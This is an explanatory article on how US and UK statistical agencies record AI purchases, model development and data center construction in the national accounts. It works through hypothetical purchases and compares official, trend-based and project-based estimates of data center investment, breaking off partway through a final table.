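# How national statistical agencies classify and measure AI investment and output

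## How national accounts record investment and output

National accounts measure what an economy produces and what its people and businesses spend and earn. Their best-known figure is gross domestic product (GDP), the value of goods and services produced in a country in a period, minus the inputs used up in making them. Statisticians assemble GDP from thousands of entries for products, industries and types of asset. They designed most of these entries before artificial intelligence was a large business, so they record AI purchases under software, computers, buildings, research or business services, without separating them from other purchases in those categories.

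The way national accounts classify a purchase of AI affects their totals. Two buyers can pay the same price for the same chatbot, yet one payment will add to GDP directly while the other will count as a cost of producing something else. Readers need to understand the rules behind this difference to judge the size of AI from official figures, or to look there for early signs of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy on a scale comparable to the Industrial Revolution.

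### Three ways to add up GDP

The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) compiles the U.S. national accounts, which it calls the national income and product accounts (NIPAs). BEA's *NIPA Handbook* describes three ways to measure GDP, which in principle give the same number.

The production approach takes each industry's output and subtracts its intermediate consumption, which is the goods and services it uses up in production, such as electricity or rented office space. The result is the industry's value added, and the value added of all industries sums to GDP. Without the subtraction, statisticians would count a car's tires twice, once at the tire plant and again in the price of the car. In 2012, the gross output of all US industries was $29.2 trillion, while GDP was $16.3 trillion.

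The expenditure approach adds up what final users buy:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

Consumption here is mostly household spending. Investment covers fixed investment, explained below, plus changes in businesses' inventories. The government term covers both day-to-day services and the assets that public bodies buy. Statisticians subtract imports because the other terms already include them. If an American firm pays $10,000 for a server built in Taiwan, investment and imports both rise by $10,000 and GDP does not change. The subtraction removes foreign production counted in investment; it does not mean that the import shrank the economy. This correction matters a great deal when economists estimate AI's share of growth.

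The income approach sums what producers pay out or keep: employee compensation, taxes on production and imports less subsidies, net operating surplus (a profit-like item), and depreciation.

*Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence* (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, 2025), a paper by three BEA economists, uses a hypothetical AI purchase to show that the production, expenditure and income approaches give the same total. A telecommunications company pays a computer systems design firm $100 for a customer service program that includes AI. The design firm spends $20 on inputs such as rent and electricity, so its value added is $80, and its suppliers account for the other $20. On the expenditure side, the $100 is investment in software. On the income side, it splits into $60 of pay and $40 of gross operating surplus, which is net surplus plus depreciation.

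In practice, the three approaches give different totals because they draw on different sources. BEA publishes the gap between its expenditure and income totals as a "statistical discrepancy". The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) says in its August 2026 article *Data centres and the UK National Accounts* that it reconciles the three once a year in supply and use tables. These tables match each product with the industries that make it and the buyers that use it.

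### What counts as investment

Fixed investment, which the international standard calls gross fixed capital formation, is spending on assets used in production for more than a year. This one-year rule is the main test for the asset boundary, the line between fixed investment and all other spending. The rule depends on how long an asset is used in production, not how long it physically lasts. The United Nations' *Capital account*, a draft chapter of the 2025 edition of the standard, gives the example of coal, which keeps for centuries but is never a fixed asset because a power station can burn it only once.

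BEA sorts business investment into structures, equipment and "intellectual property products", a group that includes software, research and development (R&D), and artistic originals. It does not count electricity or advertising as investment, as Klein (2025) notes in *The Macro Impact of AI on GDP*, but it does count R&D, even though companies usually book it as an operating expense. Some businesses write off software at once, while others spread the cost over years. For consistency, BEA treats software purchases as investment in both cases if the software has a service life of at least a year, according to its *Private Fixed Investment* (2019).

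The boundary between investment and intermediate costs is a convention, and statisticians have moved it. The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) began to count software as investment in 1999 and R&D in 2013. Before 1999, it treated software that businesses bought as an intermediate cost. Each change raised measured GDP without any increase in actual production.

Household purchases generally count as consumption rather than investment. A computer that a family buys for its own use may last six years, but it is still consumption because the family does not use it to produce anything that the accounts recognize as output. The main exception is a new home, which counts as investment.

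Businesses also make assets for themselves, which is called own-account production. This matters for AI because so many firms write their own software. These assets are not sold, so there is usually no price to record, and statisticians instead add up the costs of pay, materials and, in the US accounts, a return on the equipment the programmers used. An obvious weakness of this method is that programs that cost the same to write are recorded at the same value, however useful they are. In a variation on Highfill and colleagues' example, the telecommunications company develops the AI itself, which BEA would record as $50 of R&D, and then builds the program around it, which BEA would record as $50 of software. GDP again rises by $100, but all the value added now belongs to the telecommunications industry.

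When one business holds the title to an asset and another uses it, the investment is attributed to the economic owner, the business that bears the risks and receives the benefits. For example, a company that leases servers under a financial lease takes on those risks and benefits, so ONS records the investment as that company's. Under an operating lease, the leasing firm keeps the risks and benefits, so the investment is recorded as the leasing firm's.

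GDP is "gross" because it does not subtract the depreciation of assets. The draft *System of National Accounts 2025* (2024) acknowledges that value added should be net, since depreciation is a cost of production, but keeps the gross measure alongside the net one because depreciation is hard to estimate and analysts have long worked with gross figures. This matters for AI because spending on a domestically built server that will be obsolete in five years adds as much to this year's GDP as equal spending on a building that will last fifty.

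All these entries begin as sums of money. To separate changes in quantity from changes in price, statisticians divide spending by a deflator, a price index for the product. Suppose that spending on some kind of computer rises by 10% while the price of a comparable machine falls by 20%. The quantity has then risen by 37.5%, since 1.10 ÷ 0.80 = 1.375. BEA counts an improvement in quality as an increase in quantity, so to compare prices, someone has to judge how much better this year's machine is than last year's.

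### Industry, product and asset

Statisticians sort the same economy in several ways, and three of them matter most for AI.

Classification by industry gives each business a code for its main activity, under NAICS in North America, SIC in the UK and NACE in the European Union. Classification by product groups goods and services by what they are, regardless of who sells them. Classification by asset covers only things bought to last, and sorts them into groups such as buildings, computer equipment and software.

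National accounts record a bank's use of AI to detect fraud differently depending on how the bank obtains the program, even if the job and the kind of technology are the same. If the bank commissions the program from a computer systems design firm, the product is custom software, the asset is software, and the value added belongs mainly to the computer systems design industry. If the bank's own staff write the program, the asset is still software, but the value added is counted in finance. If the bank pays monthly for a fraud-detection service over the internet, the product is a computer service and the bank has no asset. Figures for the software industry would therefore miss the program written by the bank's staff, and figures for software investment would miss the monthly service.

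Industry codes are even less precise when the data come from whole companies. In BEA's example, the profits of "steel-manufacturing companies" include whatever those companies earn from plants that make no steel, and exclude the profits of steel plants owned by companies classified in other industries. The same problem would arise with a retailer that has a large cloud computing business.

The main US investment tables classify investment by type of asset and do not show which industry bought the assets. They can show that software investment rose, for example, but not whether banks or hospitals accounted for the increase. BEA publishes the breakdown by industry separately, in its fixed assets accounts.

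### Four purchases

To see how the rules work together, suppose an American company buys a three-year software licence for $3,000, paid at the start, an AI subscription at $100 a month, and a $10,000 server made entirely abroad. A household buys the same AI subscription at the same price. For simplicity, assume that the licence and subscriptions come from American firms with no imported inputs, and that the company's own sales do not change.

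| Purchase | Spending in the first year | Where it lands | Direct addition to GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company: three-year software licence | $3,000 | Fixed investment (software) | $3,000 |
| Company: AI subscription | $1,200 | Intermediate consumption | $0 |
| Company: imported server | $10,000 | Fixed investment (equipment), offset by imports | $0 |
| Household: AI subscription | $1,200 | Consumption | $1,200 |

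The buyers spend $15,400 and GDP rises by $4,200. Had domestic firms built the server from domestic parts, the figure would have been $14,200.

The AI provider earns $1,200 from each of the two subscriptions, and its value added rises both times. But the company that subscribes has $1,200 more in costs and no change in sales, so its value added falls by $1,200, which cancels the provider's gain. A company's inputs normally enter GDP through the price of what it sells, so counting the subscription separately would count it twice. Highfill and colleagues give the example of a firm that pays $25 for three months' use of an AI code generator and then sells a custom program for $100. GDP rises by $100, of which $25 is the AI provider's value added and $75 is the software firm's. If the code generator also made the programmers faster, the gain should appear in the software firm's surplus, where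 it can't be distinguished from other sources of profit.

Software licences and subscriptions differ only in the terms of the contract. ONS counts software licensed for more than a year as an asset, and software licensed for a year or less as intermediate consumption. Under the United Nations' draft chapter, the classification also depends on who carries the risk. Regular payments under a multiyear contract can count as buying an asset if the customer has become the economic owner of the copy, while regular payments without a long-term contract are payments for a service. A software publisher could therefore reduce recorded investment by moving its customers from three-year licences to monthly plans, even though every customer would still be running the same program.

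Many AI services are sold on short-term or metered contracts. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026), AI developers mainly sell monthly or annual subscriptions, priced per user, and access for other companies' software, priced per million tokens (a token is roughly a word). When businesses buy these services, most of that spending should count as intermediate consumption.

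### Who compiles the figures

In the United States, the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) compiles GDP but collects only part of the underlying data. The Census Bureau surveys businesses and construction, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) produces price indexes and data on employment and wages, and the National Science Foundation runs the surveys behind the R&D estimates. For example, BEA's figures for ready-made software start from sales receipts in the Census Bureau's Economic Census. BEA deflates these receipts with an index that it derives from a BLS price series and adjusts for quality.

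In Britain, the Office for National Statistics does most of this work. It runs the business surveys, produces the main price indexes and compiles the accounts. In the European Union, each country's statistical office compiles its national accounts under common rules, and Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, checks the results and publishes them in comparable form.

National statistical agencies take their shared concepts from the System of National Accounts (SNA), a standard issued jointly by the United Nations, the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the World Bank and the European Commission. Each agency decides how and when to apply it. Most published figures are still based on the 2008 edition (2008 SNA). Its successor, the 2025 SNA, provides for a separate AI item within software.

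How finely an agency can divide its categories depends on the data its surveys have collected, so the level of detail can be uneven. Highfill and colleagues point out that the US supply and use tables distinguish three kinds of powered circular saw blade for woodworking but have one category for all engineering services. The tables have no category for AI, so they count AI chips with other chips and AI programs with other software. No main national account has had a separate line for AI. The OECD working paper *Advancing the Measurement of Investments in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) therefore uses patents, university courses and workforce statistics to estimate what share of each broader category is AI in EU countries.

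## AI models and AI services in US GDP

BEA has no asset category for AI. Highfill and colleagues see AI as something that leads businesses to create familiar types of assets, such as research, software and the machinery that makes chips, rather than as a type of asset itself. The cost of a chatbot therefore enters US GDP partly while a company is developing the underlying model, the trained program that produces the answers, and partly as customers pay for access.

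### Buying, building and renting AI software

In Highfill and colleagues' example, GDP rises by $100 whether a telecommunications company pays a design firm $100 for an AI customer service program or writes the program itself. If the company writes it, the whole $100 is recorded as gross operating surplus and none as pay. The company already employs the staff and, in this example, needs no extra inputs, so its costs don't change. Recording the new assets raises its output by $100, and because surplus is output minus costs, surplus rises by the same amount. This profit-like measure therefore increases even though the company has made no additional sales and doesn't yet know how well the program works.

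BEA's cost-based value for in-house software will often be lower than a sale price. Suppose a telecommunications company buys a program for $100 from a design firm, which spends $50 on pay and $20 on other inputs and keeps $30 as surplus. If the telecommunications company wrote the same program itself with the same $70 of pay and inputs, BEA would value the asset at $70 plus an allowance for the use of equipment. The total would probably be less than $100 because it would leave out some of the design firm's profit.

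When a software firm rents an AI code generator for $25 and sells the resulting program for $100, the value of the AI in the program is hard to measure. Highfill and colleagues warn against using the $25, since the tool probably made the programmers more productive too.

In their figures, the software firm pays its staff $55 and keeps $20. If it would have paid staff $90 and kept $10 without the tool, then the tool has replaced $35 of pay with $25 of AI services and $10 of extra surplus. The program adds $100 to GDP in both cases, so GDP rises only if the programmers use the time saved to produce something else.

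### Households, governments and free users

The buyers in these examples are all businesses. Households' AI subscriptions count as consumption. Carpinelli and colleagues explain how BEA would classify payments by other buyers. A foreign firm's use of Google's cloud computing from a US data center would be an export of computer services, and the Department of Defense's cost of running its models on Microsoft's cloud would be government consumption.

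If a private company bought the same service, it would be an intermediate cost, reflected in the price of what the company sells. The Defense Department does not charge for defense, and statisticians value most government services at what they cost to provide, so a more expensive input raises recorded government output.

How much AI spending falls into each group affects GDP, but Carpinelli and colleagues know of no data on the split. They assume that final users buy a large share of computing and AI services, because few businesses outside the AI industry had adopted AI when they wrote in January 2026. They calculate that a rack of AI servers costs about $4.5 million to install and $0.2 million a year to run, and rents for $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year. From this they infer that annual sales from new AI data centers could soon add about as much to GDP as the investment in them. The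 inference depends heavily on the assumption about buyers, because the rent would add nothing directly to GDP if, for example, a car maker rented the rack to run its production line.

Free chatbots are even harder to measure because they have no price, so BEA records no household consumption when people use them. If a provider rents $10 million of computing to answer free users' questions, its value added falls by $10 million, value added at the cloud company and its suppliers rises by the same amount, and GDP does not change. Advertising makes little difference to GDP, because an advertiser's payment is an input to whatever the advertiser sells. If a household switches from a $20 monthly subscription to the free version, measured consumption falls by $20 a month, even if the household asks as many questions as before. BEA's *Digital Economy* web page lists the agency's research, including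 papers from 2016 and 2017 on valuing "free" media and digital services, but BEA has not added such values to GDP.

The same gap occurs when a developer releases a model for anyone to download. A company that runs the model on servers it already owns buys no AI for BEA to record, though it may buy more electricity. This probably matters little in the United States for now. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), cites a March 2026 poll in which fewer than 6% of consumers who used AI used open-source models. The paper also reports large recent gains for open models on low-cost platforms that serve heavy users.

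### One model, from training to sales

AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable models, use computing in three ways, according to Carollo and colleagues. Research consists largely of small experimental runs that test new data and methods. Training produces the final model, and the initial training of a leading model can occupy tens of thousands of specialized chips. Inference means running the finished model to answer customers. Some labs, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, have relied on cloud companies for this computing.

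An imaginary US lab spends $100 million developing a model in one year, of which $40 million goes to staff and $60 million to rented computing for research and training. The next year it sells access to the model for $150 million and rents $45 million of computing for inference. This example leaves out imports and assumes that the lab's business customers sell no more than before.

| Transaction | Amount | How BEA would record it | Direct addition to GDP |
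|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1: developing the model | $100 million | Fixed investment (R&D or software) | $100 million |
| Year 2: computing for inference | $45 million | Intermediate consumption | $0 |
| Year 2: access sold to US businesses | $60 million | Intermediate consumption | $0 |
| Year 2: access sold to US households | $50 million | Consumption | $50 million |
| Year 2: access sold abroad | $30 million | Exports | $30 million |
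| Year 2: access sold to US government agencies | $10 million | Government spending | $10 million |

In the first year, the lab sells nothing, but it produces an asset for its own use, valued at its cost of $100 million. BEA deducts the $60 million of rented computing, so the lab's value added is $40 million. The cloud company and its suppliers account for the other $60 million. Carpinelli and colleagues simplify this by directly counting as investment the computing that OpenAI rents to train a model, which gives the same total. The total would be wrong only if BEA counted the cloud company's $60 million in addition to the $100 million model.

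In the second year, the lab has sales of $150 million and spends $45 million on computing, so its value added is $105 million. The cloud company and its suppliers add $45 million. The businesses that bought access have $60 million more in costs and the same sales, so their value added falls by $60 million. GDP therefore rises by $90 million, which equals the payments by households, foreigners and government agencies. If access to the model allowed the businesses to produce and sell $60 million more, GDP would rise by $150 million instead.

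How BEA treats the first year's costs depends on how the lab reports them. Highfill and colleagues class developing AI as R&D and building an application around it as software. The two are hard to separate inside a lab, where the same engineers may do both, but moving a cost from R&D to software doesn't change GDP. The distinction between development and day-to-day operation matters more. BEA's R&D estimates rest mainly on surveys in which companies report their own research spending. If the lab's accountants treated its whole cloud bill as an operating expense and left it out of their survey answers, BEA would record $40 million of investment in the first year instead of $100 million, and GDP would be $60 million lower, even though the lab had trained the same model.

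GDP includes both the cost of creating the model and the sales that the model later makes possible, just as it includes both a factory and the goods made there. This rarely misleads anyone about a long-lived factory, but AI models can go out of date quickly. If rivals' products make the lab's model worthless by the end of the second year, GDP over the two years is still $190 million, but only $90 million remains after subtracting the model's $100 million of depreciation. Part of the $60 million server rent also covers the depreciation of machines that BEA already counted as investment when the cloud company bought them, and GDP counts this amount again as part of the model's cost. Net domestic product subtracts the depreciation of both the model and the servers.

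### Why a model can be worth far more than its recorded cost

BEA would record the lab's investment as $100 million regardless of how much revenue the model later brought in. The lab keeps the model and sells only access to it, so BEA has no sale price it could use to correct the figure.

A successful model can be worth much more than it cost because one training run can serve any number of customers, each of whom adds only the cost of inference. If running the service in the second year takes $25 million of staff time on top of the $45 million of computing, the lab keeps a surplus of $80 million. Three such years would yield a surplus of $240 million from an asset that BEA recorded at $100 million. The accounts eventually include the extra value that customers pay for, as part of the lab's surplus, but not any benefit to users beyond the price they pay.

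Technical progress can widen the gap between cost and value. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms make models three times more efficient each year. If that held for training, the lab could produce an equally good model a year later with $20 million of computing instead of $60 million. With the same $40 million of staff costs, recorded investment would fall from $100 million to $60 million. The accounts would show an unchanged quantity of investment only if BEA's deflator for this kind of asset also fell by 40%, and a price index is difficult to build for assets that are not sold.

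Cost can also overstate value. The $100 million includes failed experiments, as R&D figures generally do. There is a case for counting them, since a lab has to pay for failures to find the methods that work. Across many labs, recorded cost might even be close to what investors expected the models to be worth when they paid for them. But it is a poor guide to the value of any single model, and it would not reflect a sudden jump in what models can do for the same money.

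### AI's part in software investment and output

Official figures for software investment combine AI models with payroll programs and video games. The Bureau of Labor Statistics article *AI and the rise of software investment* (Maharaj, Forshay and Janocha Redmond, May 2026) compares the business cycles of 2007–19 and 2019–24. Investment by private businesses grew faster in the later cycle. Growth in equipment investment slowed, but investment in intellectual property products rose substantially, with software growing faster than both R&D and artistic originals.

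The article's most specific evidence comes from the publishing industry, which covers software publishers as well as newspapers and books. The industry more than doubled its investment in ready-made and in-house software in 2022 and continued to invest in the following years. Maharaj and colleagues suggest that rapid growth in software investment from 2021 to 2024 "may be one indication" of rising AI use. This evidence is weak, partly because OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, so the doubling that year came mostly before the boom in generative AI. The data also don't measure how much of the new software contained AI. Software investment leaves out most of the monthly subscriptions through which businesses now get AI, so it could miss a large rise in use.

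Real software investment grew at annual rates of 18.8% and 26.6% in the first two quarters of 2025, then 3.1% in the third, according to Carpinelli and colleagues. BEA's first estimate for the third quarter of 2026 was 9.6% (Rainey 2026, *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*).

Federal Reserve staff have tried to measure AI's part in software by looking at the companies that make models. Carollo and colleagues, who did most of their analysis in June 2026, write that those companies "now account for a noticeable fraction of software industry gross output". Gross output includes the value of inputs, so this fraction is not a share of GDP. The imaginary lab has sales of $150 million but value added of $105 million, because it rents so much computing. If real labs spend more of their revenue on inputs than other software companies do, their share of the industry's value added is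 smaller than their share of its gross output.

It is also hard to decide which revenue to include in the calculation. Google and Meta develop leading models but do not disclose the revenue of their AI research units, as Carpinelli and colleagues point out. The companies earn some of their AI revenue through other products, and BEA may record it in other industries.

### BEA's design for an AI account

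To measure AI production properly, BEA would need to separate it from the categories that now include it. Highfill and colleagues propose doing this in a thematic account, a set of tables that regroups national accounts data around one subject. BEA has made such accounts for the marine economy, which it put at 1.8% of GDP in 2022, and for the digital economy, which it put at 10.0%. Thematic accounts can overlap. AI software would belong to both the AI account and the digital economy account, so adding their totals would count it twice.

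BEA would start from the supply and use tables and choose the product categories that contain AI. It would then estimate what share of each category is AI, and use the tables to work out which industries produced the AI and how much value added, employment and pay it involved. If a category of software had output of $100 billion and BEA estimated from outside data that 10% of it was AI, the account would include $10 billion of output. If BEA then applied the industry's average ratio of value added to output, say 60%, the contribution to GDP would be $6 billion. That ratio could easily be wrong for AI labs, because their computing bills make them unlike the average software company.

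The account needs a definition of AI, and US agencies do not share one. The Census Bureau's description includes data analytics and text analytics, which many businesses used long before chatbots. The National Institute of Standards and Technology describes AI as software or hardware that can learn to solve complex problems or do tasks requiring human-like perception and thought. The US patent office counts an invention as AI if it uses at least one of eight technologies, which include speech, machine vision and AI hardware. A broad definition could make the AI economy look large mainly because it includes older software.

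Highfill and colleagues suggest a scope of four areas that appear in most definitions: chip manufacturing, software (both sold and built in-house), computer and data services, and R&D. They say a case could be made for including data center construction, but leave the question open. They look for data that could separate AI from everything else in each area, and find serious problems with the data for all four.

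US trade statistics have dozens of semiconductor categories, but these mix AI chips with other chips. A private firm, International Data Corporation, sells estimates of revenue from AI hardware, software and services, but BEA might not be able to afford them. The financial reports of large chip companies such as Nvidia are free, and could cover much of the market because a few companies dominate it. However, these reports do not always separate US production from production abroad. This is a serious flaw for an estimate of US GDP, since Nvidia designs its chips in the United States but relies on Asian plants to make them.

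For software and computer services, BEA could use the number and pay of people in certain jobs, as it has in earlier thematic accounts. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes these figures for jobs such as data scientist, database architect and software tester. Many of these people do no AI work, so Highfill and colleagues suggest that the total might serve as a ceiling. That would hold only if few AI engineers were counted under other job titles, such as software developer. Pay is also a poor guide to labs' spending on computing, which may grow much faster than their staff.

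Much of the cost of training models belongs in R&D, and the missing R&D data would be fairly simple to collect. The National Science Foundation first asked about AI in its survey of business research in 2019, and 2,590 companies reported spending on it. The foundation has not asked consistently since then, so BEA lacks a steady series for the years in which labs' spending rose sharply. Federal AI research is no easier to total, because Highfill and colleagues would have to search each agency's budget documents for AI projects.

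Other sources could at least serve as a check. In a 2019 survey, about 0.5% of private firms said they had sold AI technologies in 2016–18. The share of US patent applications that contained AI rose from 9% in 2002 to nearly 16% in 2018. Neither figure is in dollars, and both end before the current boom. To measure real growth, BEA would also need price indexes for AI products. These would probably have to be based on private data until government agencies collect their own.

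The obstacles are partly financial. A thematic account needs its own staff and often purchased data, and BEA usually pays for one with funds from Congress or another agency. In an April 2026 policy brief, Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak repeated the design from their 2025 paper almost unchanged, and again warned that new government surveys "would take many years" to produce usable data.

### The promised "American AI economy" statistics

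Two months later, in a blog post of June 15, 2026, BEA director Arora (2026) announced that the agency would release experimental statistics on "the size of the American AI economy" before the end of the year. Arora described them as early estimates of how much AI production contributes to US economic activity through data center construction, algorithm development, energy use and other activities.

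This scope is wider than the four areas in the 2025 paper. If construction counts toward the AI economy, the total could fall when companies finish building a wave of data centers, just as they begin using them to provide AI services. A data center's electricity is an input to the computing it sells, and that computing is an input to a lab's services, so BEA would have to sum value added, not sales, to avoid counting the electricity three times. Arora's post does not give a method or a definition of AI.

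BEA does not appear to have published the statistics by early December 2026. At the start of September, its *Release Schedule* listed no AI release for the rest of the year, although it included outdoor recreation statistics with a date to be announced. BEA has published working papers on AI and a study of growth by industry. The study accompanied the April 2026 update of a production account that BEA compiles with the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and it examined how "AI-related" industries performed up to 2024 (BEA, 2026). Its figures cover whole industries, including their non-AI output, so they can't replace an estimate of AI output.

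## The US data center category

BEA has not yet published a figure for AI output, but since September 2025 it has published one for investment in data centers, which house much of the AI industry's computing. In that month's annual update, BEA (2025) split investment in office buildings into "data centers" and "general, financial, and other" offices because data center construction had risen sharply.

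BEA's old category for office structures combined data centers with ordinary offices, which obscured a boom in data center spending. The category's total was $101.0 billion in 2023 and $102.4 billion in 2025, according to FRED's *Private fixed investment in structures*, a data page of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. The total barely moved because spending on data centers rose while spending on ordinary offices fell.

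Separating data centers from offices doesn't change total spending in dollars, but BEA also changed the deflator. It previously adjusted all office construction, including data centers, with a price index for new office buildings. For data centers, it now averages two indexes, one for industrial buildings and one for warehouses. Data centers are probably more like these buildings than like office towers, but neither index measures data center prices. If the prices of data centers' cooling and electrical systems rise faster than the average of the two indexes, BEA will record part of the increase as additional construction.

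BEA's series begins in 2020 because annual updates typically go back only five years (BEA, 2025). The Census Bureau series that BEA relies on begins in January 2014.

### How the Census Bureau counts construction

The Census Bureau defines data centers as buildings that contain the hardware for storing, processing and transmitting digital information. The category's boundary is not entirely clear, because the Bureau classifies "computer centers" under general offices.

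Each month the Census Bureau surveys a sample of projects from a list compiled by Dodge Construction Network, a private data company. Project managers report the value of the work done that month. If a $600 million building takes 20 months and the work proceeds evenly, it adds $30 million a month to the statistics. BEA uses these figures for its quarterly estimates of investment.

The Census Bureau's headline release, *Monthly Construction Spending, September 2026* (2026), doesn't show data centers. It gives only a total for private offices, $145.6 billion at an annual rate. NAIOP, a commercial real estate association, notes in *Construction bump turns to slump* that the data center figures are in a separate file of historical data.

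*Data center boom stays red-hot* (Peck, 2026) reports that spending on data centers reached an annual rate of $105.2 billion in October 2026, up 93.9% from a year earlier. An annual rate is what a year's spending would be if the month's seasonally adjusted pace continued. In January 2014, the rate was $1.6 billion. Data centers now account for more than two-thirds of private office construction, compared with 11% before the pandemic.

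Revisions can substantially change the figures for recent months. In March, Building Design+Construction's *Data center construction spending outpaces office market for the first time* (2026) put spending in December 2025 at about $3.5 billion, or $42 billion a year. Peck's later figures imply an annual rate of $54 billion for October 2025. Seasonal adjustment may explain some of the difference, but revisions probably explain much of it.

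### What the category leaves out

The data center line covers the building but not the computers inside it. BEA counts servers, including their AI chips, as computers and peripheral equipment, much of the networking gear as communication equipment, and programs as software. Power plants fall under a different structures line, "power and communication", according to BEA's *Updated Summary of NIPA Methodologies* (2025). None of these other lines separates data centers from other uses. In its *Preview of the 2026 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (2026), BEA announced new table lines for capital transfers and food prices, but none for data center equipment.

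Most of a data center's cost is equipment. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that a 200-megawatt AI training campus costs about $8.2 billion. The table divides this sum among BEA's categories.

| Part of the campus | Cost | Share of total | Where BEA would record it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data center facility | $2.2 billion | 27% | Structures: data centers |
| Additional power infrastructure | $0.4 billion | 5% | Mainly power structures and electrical equipment |
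| Computing equipment | $5.6 billion | 68% | Mainly computers and peripheral equipment |

The facility costs about $11 million per megawatt. After cooling and other overheads, 200 megawatts can run roughly 1,170 racks of Nvidia's AI chips. The equipment, including networking and storage, works out to about $4.8 million per rack.

BEA's data center line can therefore capture at most slightly more than a quarter of the project's cost. That share falls over the life of the building because the chips become obsolete much sooner than the building does. If the operator replaces all the computing equipment once at the same cost, the facility accounts for $2.2 billion of the $13.8 billion total, or 16%.

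The line can also mislead about timing, because companies put up a building before they fill it with servers. Construction could slow while spending on equipment was still rising. For this reason, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) treat the Census series as a leading indicator in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a note by Federal Reserve staff.

### Counting spending above a trend

Economists who want a figure for whole data centers have to extract the servers from BEA's line for computers, which also includes office laptops and printers. Federal Reserve staff have a simple way to do this. Brandsaas, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Aggregate Data Center Investment with Project-level Data*, fit a trend to computer investment from 2015 to 2022 and extend it forward. They treat everything above the trend as equipment for data centers:

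data center investment = data center structures + (computer investment − trend)

The trend represents what businesses would have spent without the boom. Brandsaas and colleagues found similar trends when they ended the period in 2021 or 2023, so the result does not depend much on the cutoff, but the other assumptions are harder to defend.

The formula counts all data center buildings but only server purchases above the pre-2023 trend, which already included cloud companies' purchases for data centers. Brandsaas and colleagues put data center investment at about $60 billion a year at the end of 2024. In Van Nieuwerburgh's proportions, that would include about $16 billion for buildings, yet they report that structures alone were running at about $40 billion in the first half of 2025. Part of the gap arises because buildings are built before servers are installed, but the method probably also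 misses some of the equipment. It also omits servers that companies assemble themselves from purchased parts, because BEA's equipment line doesn't include them.

The formula also assumes that ordinary computer purchases stayed on trend. If many companies replace their laptops in the same year, the formula will count the extra spending as data center investment. If companies rent computing instead of buying their own servers, ordinary purchases will fall below the trend, and the formula will underestimate data center investment.

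Higher prices have a similar effect, since the method uses spending in dollars. Carollo and colleagues report that the boom has raised the price of memory chips, which go into laptops as well as AI servers. If businesses that spend $100 billion a year on ordinary computers buy the same number of machines after the price rises by 10%, estimated data center investment rises by $10 billion, even though no data center has bought anything more.

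These errors are likely to grow as the trend runs further beyond 2022, and Soto and colleagues warn that such estimates may become less reliable. The method works best for a surge too large for ordinary computer purchases to explain, as in 2025, and is less suited to detecting a modest slowdown several years later. Even a perfect estimate would not measure AI alone, because data centers also store email and stream video.

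### Estimating from construction plans

BEA publishes its figures after the spending occurs. To get an earlier estimate, Brandsaas and colleagues used Dodge's records of individual projects from 2003 to September 2025. They checked the largest recent projects against public announcements and concluded that the recorded values mostly include equipment as well as buildings.

The method starts with estimates of how projects usually develop. About 33% of planned data centers were abandoned. The rest took 11 months on average to go from plan to construction, and a $1 billion project then took about 19 months to complete. The method spreads each project's cost evenly over its construction period, so a $1 billion project would add about $53 million a month. Total investment for a month is the sum of these amounts for all projects under construction.

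Because nobody knows which of their current plans companies will abandon, Brandsaas and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations, each with a random draw of which projects went ahead. Averaged across the simulations, investment rose from an annual rate of about $60 billion in the fourth quarter of 2024 to $180 billion in the fourth quarter of 2025 and $370 billion in the second quarter of 2026. In 90% of the simulations, the rate for that last quarter was between about $240 billion and $450 billion. Much of the spread came from whether a few very large projects, such as Stargate, went ahead.

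The estimates closely matched the trend-based measure up to 2025, which is encouraging, but the two are not fully independent because the Census Bureau draws its sample from Dodge's list. A greater concern is that the method applies the history of small projects to very large ones. Half of the 1,711 projects used to estimate the abandonment rate were worth about $10 million or less, while the average project planned in 2025 was worth almost $2 billion. If 45% of projects were abandoned instead of 33%, average investment would be 18% lower.

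Later Census figures allow a rough check. Brandsaas and colleagues assume that structures make up 30% of data center investment when they calculate effects on GDP. On that assumption, their $180 billion for late 2025 includes $54 billion of structures, which matches the rate Peck's figures imply for October 2025. Their $370 billion for the second quarter of 2026 includes $111 billion of structures. But Peck reports that spending on structures grew by at least 8% in each of the five months to October 2026, when it reached $105.2 billion, so it averaged at most about $74 billion in the second quarter. Unless equipment made up a much larger share than expected, total investment was near the bottom of the simulated range. Spending surged about two quarters later than the average simulation suggested. Brandsaas and colleagues had warned that shortages of power, labor and equipment could cause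 such delays.

Beyond a year or so, the forecast depends mainly on plans that companies have not made yet. Investment at the end of 2027 would be about $360 billion a year if companies made new plans at a quarter of their 2024–25 pace, and more than $900 billion at twice that pace.

### Why company figures are so much larger

Journalists and investors often measure the boom by the capital spending of large technology companies, which report it every quarter. Van Nieuwerburgh puts the combined spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle at about $97 billion in 2020 and more than $400 billion in 2025, and projects more than $800 billion for 2026. The 2025 total is more than twice the annual rate that Brandsaas and colleagues estimated for all US data centers at the end of that year.

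Companies report worldwide spending, while US investment includes only assets in the United States. Company totals also include purchases unrelated to AI. Amazon, for example, spends heavily on warehouses and delivery, and Soto and colleagues note that servers and networking equipment made up only about a third of its property and equipment at the end of 2025. Companies also count land, which fixed investment excludes because it is not produced.

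The Census Bureau also counts some construction that the five companies' capital spending leaves out. When a developer builds a data center and leases it to Microsoft, the Census Bureau counts the building, but the construction cost is not part of Microsoft's capital spending. The five companies' total also excludes data centers that other businesses build for themselves.

The following table shows a year's spending, in billions of dollars, by an imaginary technology company that also leases a new US data center from a developer.

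| Item | Company's capital spending | US data center investment | BEA's data center line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers for US data centers | 8 | 8 | 0 |
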